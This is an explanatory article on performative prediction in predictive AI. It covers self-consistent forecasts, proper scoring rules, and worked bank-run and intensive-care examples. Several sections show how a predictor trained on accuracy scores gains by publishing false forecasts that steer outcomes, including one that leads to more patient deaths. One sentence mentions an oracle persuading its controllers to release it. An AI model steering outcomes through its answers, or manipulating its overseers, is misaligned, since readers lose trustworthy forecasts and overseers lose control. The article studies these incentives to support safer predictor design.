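# Outputs chosen for their consequences and outputs chosen for their accuracy in predictive AI

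## Two ways a predictor's answer can be chosen

A predictor is a system that assigns probabilities to statements about the world, such as a 70 per cent chance of rain tomorrow or a 5 per cent chance that a borrower defaults within the year. Weather services and lenders have used predictors for decades. Some newer predictors are language models that gather information and then give a probability in answer to almost any clearly worded question about the future. *AlphaBet* (2026), for instance, trains such models by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens behaviour that earned a high reward. The reward is based on how well the forecast matched the outcome.

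People usually ask for a forecast because they have a decision to make, and that decision can change the event being forecast. So a predictor might return a number because it is accurate, or because people who read it will act in a way that brings about a particular result. Much of the case for predictors as a safe form of AI depends on their never choosing a number for the second reason.

### Why restrict an AI to answering questions

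In AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined the idea in their 2012 paper *Thinking inside the box*. They worried that a superintelligent system would have great power to direct the future according to goals that might be flawed, and solving this problem in general had proved harder than expected. Restricting the system to answering questions narrows the problem, but they still found considerable difficulties.

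Question-answering systems are appealing because they do not directly affect the world and do not make long-term plans (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019, *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*). A trader could still ask about stock prices, a doctor about a diagnosis, or a politician about climate policy, and a person would take every step that followed.

A predictor that cannot act on the world directly can still affect it through its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, point out that this holds even if engineers have sealed the system off perfectly. A reader acts on the predictor's answer, and the action changes the chance of the predicted event. Their most alarming case is an oracle that persuades its controllers to release it, but they also simulate a much more ordinary case, a market in which investors read profit forecasts.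 In the simulation, a company that would have earned 6 with no forecast earns 7.8 if the oracle publishes a forecast of 6.

Everitt and colleagues show the difference in two diagrams whose arrows represent causes. In ordinary supervised learning, where a system learns from examples labeled with the right answers, no arrow runs from the system's answer to the truth. A photograph of a cat is still a photograph of a cat whatever label the system gives it. The other diagram includes that arrow. Their example is a trusted system that predicts a company's stock will be worth nothing in a week. The prediction bankrupts the company, so the answer turns out to be accurate and the system receives its full reward.

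Predictions about people often affect the outcomes they predict. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) lists economic forecasts that move prices and election predictions that move turnout. A prediction is called performative if publishing it changes the probability of what it predicts. This effect can make a forecast less accurate. In an example from *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), a traffic service predicts a clear road, and drivers switch to it and fill it up. The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought in 1928 that the effect of forecasts on outcomes made economic forecasting impossible.

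### A bank that may fail

Bank runs have been the standard illustration of a self-fulfilling prophecy since 1948, when the sociologist Robert Merton coined the phrase and explained it with an invented bank (*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, 2009). In real bank runs, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2022) describes them, a rumour that depositors are about to withdraw more than the bank can pay out leads depositors to withdraw, and in the worst case the bank collapses. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) replaces the rumour with a forecast from a newspaper's AI, which readers consult when deciding whether to take their money out.

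Take a bank of that sort, with simpler numbers. If nobody reads a forecast, the bank fails this month with probability 0.45. This is the unpublished baseline. If a newspaper prints the predictor's forecast p, depositors react to it, and the bank then fails with probability

f(p) = 0.36 + 0.4p.

The response function f gives the true probability of the event once people have seen the forecast p. When the forecast probability of failure is higher, more depositors leave and failure becomes more likely, but ten extra percentage points in the forecast add only four to the true probability.

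| Published forecast p | True probability of failure f(p) | Truth minus forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | +0.36 |
| 0.225 | 0.45 | +0.225 |
| 0.45 | 0.54 | +0.09 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.72 | −0.18 |

Publishing a forecast of zero reassures depositors and lowers the risk to 0.36, whereas publishing nothing leaves it at 0.45. That baseline of 0.45 is correct only while it is unpublished. Once the newspaper prints it, the risk rises to 0.54. Correcting the forecast to 0.54 raises the risk to 0.576, and a further correction to 0.576 raises it to about 0.59. Each correction closes 60 per cent of the remaining gap to 0.60. A published forecast of 0.60 needs no further correction, because f(0.60) = 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60.

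A forecast p is a self-consistent prediction, or fixed point, if it is still correct after publication, meaning that f(p) = p. For the bank, p = 0.36 + 0.4p gives 0.6p = 0.36, so p = 0.60.

In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered Morgenstern by showing that such a number exists whenever f is continuous, meaning free of jumps. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give Simon's argument as a drawing exercise. The forecast runs along the bottom of a square and the resulting probability up the side, and a diagonal marks where the two are equal. Any unbroken pencil line from the left edge to the right edge must touch that diagonal at least once. It may touch more than once. The response function that Oesterheld and colleagues chose for their bank is a curve with three self-consistent forecasts, at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The straight line used here rises more slowly than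 the diagonal, so it crosses only once.

### Forecasting an effect, allowing for it, aiming at it

A predictor might handle the fact that its answer has effects in any of three ways, and the argument over whether predictors have goals goes wrong when people confuse the three.

A predictor can predict the effects of its own forecasts. For example, someone asks what will happen to the bank if the newspaper prints 0.90, and the predictor returns 0.72. This is an ordinary question about cause and effect, and the predictor could fill in the whole table above without anyone publishing a forecast. A predictor that could not do this would be a poor one, since its own forecasts affect what happens.

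The predictor can also let its answer depend on those effects, because they change what is true. When asked for a forecast that the newspaper will print, it returns 0.60 instead of 0.45 because of the forecast's effect on depositors. It treats that effect as a fact about the bank, like the size of the bank's reserves. The calculation doesn't depend on whether failure is good or bad. If 0.36 + 0.4p were the probability that a hospital appeal reaches its target, the self-consistent answer would still be 0.60.

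In the third case, steering, a predictor chooses an answer because of the outcome it brings about. A predictor that printed zero to calm depositors would be steering. It would cut the risk from 0.60 to 0.36, and its forecast would be wrong by 36 points. Many people would approve of the motive, but a system that picks its answers to save banks is pursuing a goal and might pursue others. The goal could also be a smaller forecast error. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways for a model to achieve low error, which are learning the world as it stands and steering the world towards a state that permits smaller errors.

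A predictor can steer without lying. In the example of the bank with three self-consistent forecasts, a predictor that always returned 0.1 because the bank would then probably survive would be steering, even though every forecast it made would be correct. A predictor that returned the baseline of 0.45, without allowing for how its readers would react, would be wrong by nine points but would not be steering. Everitt and colleagues expect systems trained by ordinary supervised learning to behave in this second way, answering as if their answers had no effect, whether or not they do.

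Proposals differ in how strictly they limit a predictor. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, want a predictor that forecasts the effects of its own outputs but never picks an output to influence events. They call it "disinterested" because it has no stake in which outcomes follow. Rubi and Johannes, writing on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, propose a stricter "consequence-blind" oracle, which chooses its answer as if the answer had no effect on the rest of the world. This removes steering, but it can also remove the step from 0.45 to 0.60, so the forecast may be wrong on the day the newspaper prints it.

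### What makes honesty the best policy

A single bank's outcome cannot show whether a 0.60 forecast of failure was right or wrong, so graders use a scoring rule, a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. In 1950 Brier proposed one that a dishonest forecaster could not "play" (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*). The Brier score is the penalty (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.60 gets a penalty of 0.16 if the bank fails and 0.36 if it survives.

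A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who reports a true belief can expect a score at least as good as any other report would earn, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. To see that the Brier score qualifies, put the forecast in a sealed envelope, so that no depositor reads it and the probability of failure stays at 0.45. The expected penalty for writing down p is

0.45(1 − p)² + 0.55p².

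Writing 0.45 costs 0.2475 on average. Writing 0.60 costs 0.27, and so does writing 0.30. The pattern is general. For an event with probability q, the expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which multiplies out to p² − 2pq + q, and this equals

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first part is the penalty for departing from the truth, and it is zero only when p = q. The second part measures how uncertain the event is, and the number in the envelope cannot change it. The honest number therefore has the best expected score. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark that grades AI forecasting agents on prediction-market questions, relies on this result and contrasts it with trading profit, which an agent can raise by betting heavily on near-certainties without forecasting any better.

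The standard training objective for language models is the logarithmic scoring rule with its sign reversed, as Oesterheld and colleagues note, and that rule is also strictly proper.

The argument depends on two assumptions. One is that the forecaster cares only about the average score. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) considers an analyst whose honest report earns 93.75 if a project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, an average of 81.25. An analyst who dislikes risk can prefer to move the report towards one half, because a report of exactly one half earns 75 whether the project succeeds or fails. The assumption is less of a problem for a machine trained to minimise its average penalty.

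The other assumption is that the forecast stays in the envelope. Once the newspaper prints it, the fixed q becomes f(p), and the second part of the penalty becomes f(p)(1 − f(p)), so it also depends on the report. A forecaster can now improve its score by making the bank's fate less uncertain as well as by describing it correctly, and the score-maximising prediction need not be 0.60.

### The claim that a predictor has no goals

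*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) is an overview of the predictor that the research organisation LawZero is building. The paper calls a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess engine, for example, prefers winning to losing. According to the paper, a classifier trained only to fit its observations has no such preference, but it acquires one if its designers artificially give one class double weight.

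The claim that a predictor has no goals means that nothing selects its answers for their effects. For this to be true, training must not favour versions of the system whose answers brought about certain outcomes, and the finished system must not compare possible answers and pick one for what it would cause. The claim still allows the predictor to model its own influence in any amount of detail. It also allows the answers to have influence, which no design can prevent as long as people read them.

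Even if the claim is true, it does not establish that the predictor is safe. A predictor that is "honest" in Bengio and colleagues' sense can still be badly wrong, without aiming at any outcome, because it has too little data or a poor model of banking. Their safety argument excludes both such uncoordinated mistakes and misuse. Someone who wants the bank to fail could ask the predictor which published figure would do the most damage, get an accurate answer and print that figure. That person would have chosen the forecast for its effects, which the predictor only described.

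An accurate answer can also cause harm even when nobody chose it for its effects. When the newspaper prints 0.60, the figure is correct, but printing it makes the bank fifteen percentage points more likely to fail. Whether to publish is a choice about outcomes, and whoever runs a predictor without goals makes that choice.

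## Why scoring a forecast for accuracy can reward changing the outcome

### When a correct public forecast exists

The newspaper can print a correct forecast for the bank, 0.60, because depositors' reactions change without sudden jumps as the forecast changes. Grunberg and Modigliani worked out a version of this result for a market where suppliers respond to a price forecast (*The Predictability of Social Events*, 1954), and Simon worked out one for elections where voters respond to a poll.

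The result is a modest guarantee, because the forecaster has to know the response function to print the right number. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that this includes knowing how far the public will believe the announcement. If the newspaper had a poorer reputation, so that its forecasts moved the risk only half as far from the 0.45 baseline, the response function would be 0.405 + 0.2p and the self-consistent forecast would be about 0.51. A forecaster that knew the bank's accounts perfectly but misjudged the newspaper's reputation would print the wrong number.

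The theorem also does not guarantee that a forecaster can reach a correct forecast by successive corrections. The philosopher Roger Buck read it that way, and Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, replied that he had made a tempting mistake. Suppose a bank's owners put in more money the worse the forecast is, so that the true risk after a forecast of p is f(p) = 1 − p. A forecast of 0.50 is correct. But a forecaster who starts at 0.30 finds a true risk of 0.70, publishes that, finds a true risk of 0.30, and alternates between the two forever.

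Whether a self-consistent forecast is unique depends on how strongly people react to forecasts. The Lipschitz constant of f, written L, is the largest change in the true probability per unit of change in the forecast. For the original bank, L is 0.4. If L is below 1, there can be only one self-consistent forecast, as Oesterheld and colleagues note. Two different self-consistent forecasts, p and q, would have to satisfy f(p) − f(q) = p − q, which is impossible because f(p) and f(q) are always closer together than p and q when L is below 1.

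When the reaction to a forecast changes abruptly at some threshold, there may be no correct forecast. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, describe a stylised Covid-19 case. Policy makers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of a large outbreak exceeds one half, and distancing always prevents the outbreak. Any forecast above one half is then followed by few cases and any other forecast by many, so no forecast is correct. Such jumps are common because decision-makers often act when a prediction crosses a threshold, as *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out. The same problem can arise without an obvious jump. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically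 correct public prediction may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data.

### Stable models and optimal models

None of this says whether a forecaster who wants a good score would choose the self-consistent forecast. The machine-learning literature on that question begins with Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), whose paper *Performative Prediction* introduced the term. They consider a whole predictive model, described by parameters θ, instead of a single forecast. Deploying the model produces a distribution of data D(θ), since people respond to its predictions. The performative risk is the model's expected loss on the data that it produces itself:

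PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θ).

Here ℓ is the loss, a penalty such as the Brier score. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, which takes into account each model's own effect on the world. A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that this one produced. Retraining a stable model on fresh data therefore gives the same model back.

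For a single forecast under a strictly proper scoring rule, if the true probability stays at f(p), the best report is f(p). A forecast p is therefore performatively stable exactly when it is self-consistent, meaning f(p) = p.

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that stable and optimal forecasts can differ. In one of the example's two cases, the forecast is ½ + θ and the true probability of heads is ½ + μ + εθ, where μ is the coin's own bias and ε is the strength of the forecast's influence. The stable value of θ is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε), which agree only when ε is zero. The bank example has the same form, with μ = 0.06 and ε = 0.4, so its stable forecast is 0.5 + 0.06/0.6 = 0.60 and its optimal forecast is 0.5 + 0.06/0.2 = 0.80.

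Their main theorem gives a condition under which repeated retraining settles down. It uses three quantities:

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far the data distribution moves when the model's parameters move by one unit.
- γ, the strong convexity of the loss, measures how steeply the loss curves upward around its minimum.
- β, the smoothness of the loss, limits how fast its slope changes as the parameters or the data change.

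If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a unique stable model, and each round multiplies the remaining distance to it by at most εβ/γ. For the Brier score, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. The bank has ε = 0.4, which is why each correction left 40 per cent of the gap to 0.60. The condition is tight in that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the assumptions is dropped. The bank with f(p) = 1 − p has ε = 1, which is exactly on the boundary.

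A second theorem limits the distance between a stable model and an optimal one to 2L_zε/γ, where L_z is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the data. Moving a distance d away from the stable model raises the loss on the existing data by at least (γ/2)d², and the resulting shift in the data can lower the loss by at most L_zεd. An optimal model's loss can't be higher than the stable model's, so (γ/2)d² can be at most L_zεd, which gives the limit. For the bank, L_z is 1 because switching the outcome from survival to failure changes the Brier penalty by at most 1. The limit is therefore 0.4, and the actual distance between 0.60 and 0.80 is 0.2.

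*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that when influence is strong, the only stable model can be the one with the highest performative risk, although Perdomo and colleagues take the theorem to mean that a stable model approximately minimises that risk. This can happen when ε is between half of γ/β and γ/β, a range in which retraining still converges. Suppose the depositors are more nervous, so that a forecast of p makes the probability of failure f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p. Retraining leads to the one correct forecast, 0.50, which has an expected Brier penalty of 0.25. Every other forecast has a lower expected penalty. A forecast of certain survival lowers the risk of failure to 0.20, a forecast of certain failure raises it to 0.80, and either one has an expected penalty of 0.20.

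How to judge such a gap depends on what the predictor is for. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) says that whoever deploys a model usually wants the optimum, and that much of the literature pursues stability as an easier substitute, though stability is also easier to certify. Oesterheld and colleagues instead want a forecast that readers can rely on, so they treat the self-consistent forecast as the standard of honesty and the optimum as a temptation to depart from it.

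### The best-scoring forecast for the bank

To see the temptation in full, take the Brier penalty and put the response function where the fixed probability used to be. If the newspaper prints p, the expected penalty is

p² − 2p·f(p) + f(p) = 0.2p² − 0.32p + 0.36.

As before, the expected squared error splits into a penalty for being wrong, (p − f(p))², and a penalty for the uncertainty of the event, f(p)(1 − f(p)).

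| Published forecast p | True probability f(p) | Penalty for being wrong | Penalty for uncertainty | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.0081 | 0.2484 | 0.2565 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.2400 | 0.2400 |
| 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.0036 | 0.2304 | 0.2340 |
| 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.0144 | 0.2176 | 0.2320 |
| 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.0324 | 0.2016 | 0.2340 |
| 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.0576 | 0.1824 | 0.2400 |

The minimum is at 0.80, the score-maximising prediction. This prediction is false, because the bank fails with probability 0.68 once the newspaper has printed it. It is also harmful, because it makes the bank eight percentage points likelier to fail than the honest forecast of 0.60 does, and 23 points likelier than if nobody had read a forecast. It scores better than the honest forecast because making the outcome more certain improves the score by more than the small inaccuracy worsens it. Every forecast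 strictly between 0.60 and 1 beats the honest one, and a forecast of 1 scores the same as the honest one.

Misreporting reduces the average penalty only slightly, by 0.008 on a penalty of 0.24. Because individual outcomes vary by chance, someone comparing the average penalties of the two policies would need about 5,500 independent banks under each before the gap reached two standard errors. A human forecaster with one bank to think about would be unlikely to learn to misreport from experience, although one who knew f could work out the advantage on paper. An optimisation process that runs over millions of scored forecasts could pick up a much smaller difference, provided that the scores reflect the forecasts' effects on the outcomes.

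### Why the choice of scoring rule does not remove the incentive

Oesterheld and colleagues give two results that rule out most hope of solving this problem by replacing the Brier score with another proper scoring rule. Their Proposition 1 shows that for any strictly proper scoring rule and any forecast strictly between 0 and 1, there is a response function for which that forecast is the only self-consistent one, yet a different forecast gets a better expected score. This response function has a Lipschitz constant below 1, so the problem can arise even when the public does not overreact to forecasts.

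Theorem 2 shows that the awkward example for each rule is the normal case. If we draw a smooth response function at random from a distribution that does not concentrate on special cases, then with probability 1 no forecast away from the extremes is both self-consistent and score-maximising.

The bank example shows why agreement is so rare. At a self-consistent forecast, the penalty for being wrong is at its minimum, so a slight change in p barely increases it. The penalty for uncertainty generally has a nonzero slope there. Under the Brier score, that slope is (1 − 2p) times the slope of f, which is zero only if the forecast has no influence at that point or p is exactly one half. At p = 0.60, it is −0.2 × 0.4 = −0.08, so the forecaster can lower the total penalty by raising the forecast slightly. Raising it further keeps helping until the next small increase would add as much to the penalty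 for being wrong as it removes from the penalty for uncertainty.

Proper scoring rules reward predictable events because of the same property that makes them reward knowledge. Suppose a bank's true risk is either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal chances. A forecaster who knows which it is reports that figure and expects a Brier penalty of 0.16. One who doesn't know reports 0.5 and expects 0.25. Under any proper rule, the informed forecaster must do at least as well on average, since she could always ignore what she knows and report 0.5 too. This means that the expected score of an honest forecast is a convex function of the true probability, and a strictly convex one if the rule is strictly proper. A strictly convex function cannot be flat. It reaches its highest value at one of the extremes, where the outcome is certain, and under the usual symmetric rules it rises towards both. Hudson (2025) points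 out in *Joint Scoring Rules* that these rules therefore give higher expected scores when the distribution of outcomes is more extreme, so a forecaster with influence over the distribution has a reason to make it more extreme.

The incentive can favor beneficial or harmful changes to the outcome. For a sounder bank, with f(p) = 0.24 + 0.4p, the honest forecast is 0.40, but the best-scoring forecast is 0.20, which is too optimistic and cuts the true risk to 0.32. Depositors might be grateful, but the forecaster would still have picked the number for its effect, without any regard for the bank.

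### How large the error can be

How wrong the best-scoring forecast can be depends on how strongly the forecast influences the outcome and on the shape of the scoring rule. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the error is at most the influence at that forecast multiplied by the ratio of the honest-score curve's slope to its curvature. A steeper slope raises this bound because it increases the reward for shifting the outcome, while stronger curvature lowers it by increasing the penalty for misreporting.

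For a yes-or-no event under the Brier score, the limit on the error is L times the forecast's distance from one half. For the bank at 0.80, this is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, which equals the actual error, since the true probability is 0.68. When L is below 1, dividing this limit by 1 − L gives a limit on the forecast's distance from the self-consistent forecast. For the bank, the result is 0.2, which is again the actual distance. In the paper's simulations with straight-line response functions, the worst cases matched the theoretical limits for all slopes up to 0.5.

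At the bank's slope of 0.4, the worst case occurs when the honest forecast is two thirds. The best-scoring forecast is then 1. When the newspaper announces that failure is certain, the true probability of failure becomes 0.80, which is 20 percentage points below the forecast and 13 points above what it would have been after an honest forecast.

With two possible outcomes, a designer who knows a limit on the forecast's influence can choose a scoring rule that makes these errors as small as desired. The proof of Theorem 5 uses a rule whose honest-score curve is an exponential, so that its curvature is very large compared with its slope. If such a rule is set up to keep the bank's error to one percentage point, the best-scoring forecast is about 0.617, against a true probability of 0.607. But the stakes then vary greatly. A small misreport lowers the expected score nearly 800 times as much when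 the true probability is near two thirds as when it is near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues expect that an AI model trained this way might predict much worse in the low-stakes region, and they note that nobody would pay a human expert millions of dollars in one range and a few cents in another. Their Theorem 6 shows that every rule with such a guarantee has this defect, and that the imbalance grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

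That option is not available with three or more outcomes, such as whether the bank will survive, fail or find a buyer. By Theorem 7, no proper rule can keep the error below a certain level for all response functions of a given strength, and when influence is weak, that level is proportional to the influence. Regularisation, which adds a term to the loss that pulls forecasts towards a fixed value, would bring stable and optimal points closer together. But the rule would then no longer be proper, and would reward misreporting even where forecasts have no influence.

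Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated events with five outcomes, using the Brier score and 1,000 randomly generated linear response functions. Of the 1,000 runs, 948 finished. They measured error as the straight-line distance between the reported probabilities and the true ones. The average error was 0.10, and the middle half of the cases ran from about 0.04 to 0.14. The reported forecast was on average 0.15 away from the self-consistent forecast. The location of the self-consistent forecast affected the size of the error more than the strength of the influence did. These figures describe random matrices, and nobody knows how closely real public responses resemble them, but they suggest that the error is often large enough to matter to a reader.

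### An intensive-care unit with a threshold

Hudson's example combines the missing fixed point with the wrong reward. A hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted mortality is above 70 per cent. For one type of patient, mortality is 90 per cent without the extra care and 20 per cent with it. No forecast for these patients can be correct, because a forecast of 70 per cent or below leads to 90 per cent mortality and a forecast above 70 per cent leads to 20 per cent mortality.

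Retraining the model on the results makes its predictions alternate between high and low. A model fitted to patients who had no extra care predicts 90 per cent mortality, so the hospital provides extra care and mortality falls to 20 per cent. A model fitted to those results predicts 20 per cent, so the hospital provides no extra care and mortality returns to 90 per cent. Perdomo and colleagues use a similar threshold to show why their theorem has to assume a limit on how sensitive outcomes are to predictions.

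The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70 per cent, which is just too low for the patients to get the extra care. Its expected Brier penalty is 0.13, made up of (0.70 − 0.90)² for being wrong and 0.90 × 0.10 for uncertainty. At 71 per cent, every patient gets the care and the penalty is 0.42. Out of 100 patients, 90 die after the first forecast and 20 after the second, so the better-scoring forecast leads to 70 more deaths.

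Most of the difference comes from the error term. Once the hospital has stepped in, a forecast of 71 per cent is 51 points too high, whereas a forecast of 70 per cent without care is only 20 points too low. The greater predictability of a 90 per cent death rate adds a smaller part. The result also depends on the hospital's threshold. If it were 40 per cent, the best-scoring forecasts would lie just above it, with a penalty of about 0.20 against at least 0.34 for any forecast that withheld care, so the patients would be treated. A score-maximising predictor saves these patients if this administrative threshold is below 50 per cent and lets them die if it is above, although the threshold has nothing to do with their interests.

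A forecaster could get round the jump by randomising. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo proves that a randomised predictor can always achieve a form of calibration, meaning that its forecasts match average outcomes, however abruptly people react. In the hospital example, it could forecast 70 per cent for five patients in every seven and slightly above 70 per cent for the other two, who would then get extra care. Out of 700 patients, 450 of the 500 without extra care would die, as would 40 of the 200 with it, for a total of 490, or 70 per cent. Every forecast would round to 70 per cent, so the record would look perfect, but only 140 patients would have died if everyone had received the care. Perdomo shows more generally that calibrated predictions of this kind can have the highest performative risk of all and explain none of the variation in outcomes.

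Another workaround is to ask for two forecasts of mortality, one with the extra care and one without it. Boeken and colleagues show that conditioning on the decision restores a correct answer if the forecast affects the outcome only through that decision and no hidden factor influences both the decision and the outcome. For these patients, the correct forecasts are 20 per cent with care and 90 per cent without it. But they don't earn the best score if the hospital picks the option with the lower predicted mortality and grades only the forecast for that option. Honest forecasts lead the hospital to give the care, and the expected penalty is 0.16. A forecaster who reports 95 per cent with care and 90 per cent without it persuades the hospital to withhold care, which lowers the expected penalty to 0.09. The hospital never tests the false forecast of 95 per cent because it withholds the care.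 Boeken and colleagues prove more generally that classical proper scoring rules don't guarantee correct forecasts in this setting. As a remedy, Hudson proposes scoring several predictors against one another.

### Predictions that come true in hospitals

Real clinical models usually fit past records rather than search for the number that will score best, and they influence outcomes through the doctors who act on their predictions. Even so, medicine offers the best evidence that a prediction can cause harm and still score well for accuracy.

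van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, work through a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give less palliative radiotherapy. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the growth rate of the tumour, and keeps the treatment for patients with good prospects. Fast-growing tumours have the worse prognosis, so those patients lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiation, so the centre has taken it from the people it helped most.

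Suppose half the patients have slow tumours and half have fast ones, and that when everyone is treated, 60 per cent of the slow group and 40 per cent of the fast group survive six months. If the fast group is no longer treated, its survival falls to 20 per cent, and overall survival drops from 50 to 40 per cent. Such a model is usually measured by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen non-survivor, with ties counting half. The model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates now differ more. In numerical experiments by van Amsterdam and colleagues, harmful deployments sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1 without any extreme assumption about the treatment's effect.

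They also show that if a model is well calibrated on the old records and stays so after doctors begin to use it, then either the doctors treat everyone as before or their changes had no effect. So a useful model should lose its calibration once doctors use it. Their theorems cover a simple setting, in which doctors previously treated all patients alike and the model divides patients into two groups.

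Retraining can make such a prediction look even better. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10 per cent predicted chance of survival. The model predicts a 9 per cent chance for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. Similar patients no longer get ECMO, more of them die, and the retrained model predicts 0 per cent. Perdomo and colleagues would call this a stable point, because the new forecast is correct for patients the hospital turns away, and further retraining would produce the same forecast even if better machines had meanwhile made the treatment worthwhile.

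These two cases are constructed. Measuring the effect in real patients is hard, because nobody can observe how someone would have fared under the treatment that a bad prognosis ruled out. *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) used expert judgement instead. The study included 2,391 patients at one centre who were unresponsive after resuscitation. The natural outcome was unknown for 1,431 of them. Most of these died after doctors withdrew life support because of a poor neurological prognosis, and the others died of organ failure or another arrest, possibly after less aggressive treatment. Small groups drawn from 38 international experts reviewed each case and estimated the chance that the patient would have woken and left hospital alive with continued support.

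In 913 cases, or 63.8 per cent, at least one expert put that chance at 1 per cent or more. In 227 cases, or 15.9 per cent, all of them did. The first figure is less alarming than it sounds, because a case counted even if only one expert gave an estimate as low as 1 per cent. The median estimate was below 1 per cent, and all the experts put the chance at 5 per cent or more in only 70 cases. The reviewers also knew that the patients had died. Still, the study gives some idea of how many deaths might have been recorded as confirming a bad prognosis that nobody had tested. Elmer and colleagues warn that research based on such records can sustain the pessimism that produced them. Studies avoid this problem if they follow patients from whom nobody withdraws life support. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues,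 2026) used that design.

*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (Mertens, 2024) distinguishes a prediction that fulfils itself by changing the outcome from one that changes only how the outcome comes about. In 518 of the cases, every expert put the chance of recovery below 1 per cent. If they were right, a bad prognosis in those cases mostly affected how and when the patient died. The cases where a prognosis could have changed the outcome are mainly among the other 913.

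Feedback in the opposite direction makes good models look inaccurate. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and drugs that keep the blood pressure up, so the warning is counted as a false alarm. If a hospital withdrew models whose accuracy fell after deployment and kept those whose accuracy rose, it might discard the sepsis model and keep the radiotherapy one. It would then be selecting models partly for their predictions' effects on patients, even though neither model aimed at anything.

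## Which training methods reward influence on outcomes

For the bank, the self-consistent forecast is 0.60 and the best-scoring forecast is 0.80. A predictor trained with the Brier penalty can end up at either number, depending on whether the training method credits a forecast for its effect on the bank.

### Two terms in the gradient

Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent. The training program calculates how the penalty would change if each parameter rose slightly, which is the gradient, and then moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the penalty. To keep the bank simple, let the forecast p be the only parameter. The expected penalty is p² − 2p·f(p) + f(p), and its derivative is

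2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p),

where f′(p) is the slope of the response function. The first term is the effect of moving the forecast while the probability of failure stays where it is, and it pulls the forecast towards the truth. The second term is the effect of moving the probability of failure itself. The bank's slope is 0.4, so the full gradient is

2(p − f(p)) + 0.4(1 − 2p).

At a forecast of 0.60, only the second term is nonzero, so gradient descent raises the forecast. At 0.80, the terms are 0.24 and −0.24, so they cancel and training stops there.

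A stop-gradient is an instruction in the training code to treat a quantity as a constant when calculating the gradient. Applying it to f(p) removes the second term and leaves 2(p − f(p)), which is zero only at 0.60. The table shows training with and without the stop-gradient, starting from the unpublished baseline, with each step equal to half the gradient.

| Updates | With the stop-gradient | With the full gradient |
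|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| 1 | 0.540 | 0.520 |
| 2 | 0.576 | 0.576 |
| 3 | 0.590 | 0.621 |
| 4 | 0.596 | 0.657 |
| 10 | 0.600 | 0.762 |

With this step size, each stop-gradient update is the same as one of the newspaper's corrections.

Much ordinary training has an implicit stop-gradient because it treats recorded outcomes as constants. After the bank fails or survives, the outcome y is recorded as a number. The program differentiates (p − y)² with y held constant and gets 2(p − y), which averages out to 2(p − f(p)). Including the second term would require information about how y would have differed under another forecast, which the recorded data do not contain.

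### Conditions for settling on a self-consistent forecast

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under a proper scoring rule the stop-gradient objective is flat at every self-consistent forecast. If the honest-score curve has positive curvature everywhere, the objective is flat only at those forecasts. They also show that small gradient steps converge to such a forecast from a nearby start if a local version of Perdomo and colleagues' condition for retraining holds. The bank meets this condition.

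This condition is sufficient but not necessary. The bank whose owners put in more money after a bad forecast, where f(p) = 1 − p, does not meet it. Full retraining overshoots 0.50 each time, so the forecast alternates between 0.30 and 0.70. With steps of one tenth of the gradient, the forecast moves from 0.30 to 0.38 to 0.428 and on towards 0.50 without overshooting.

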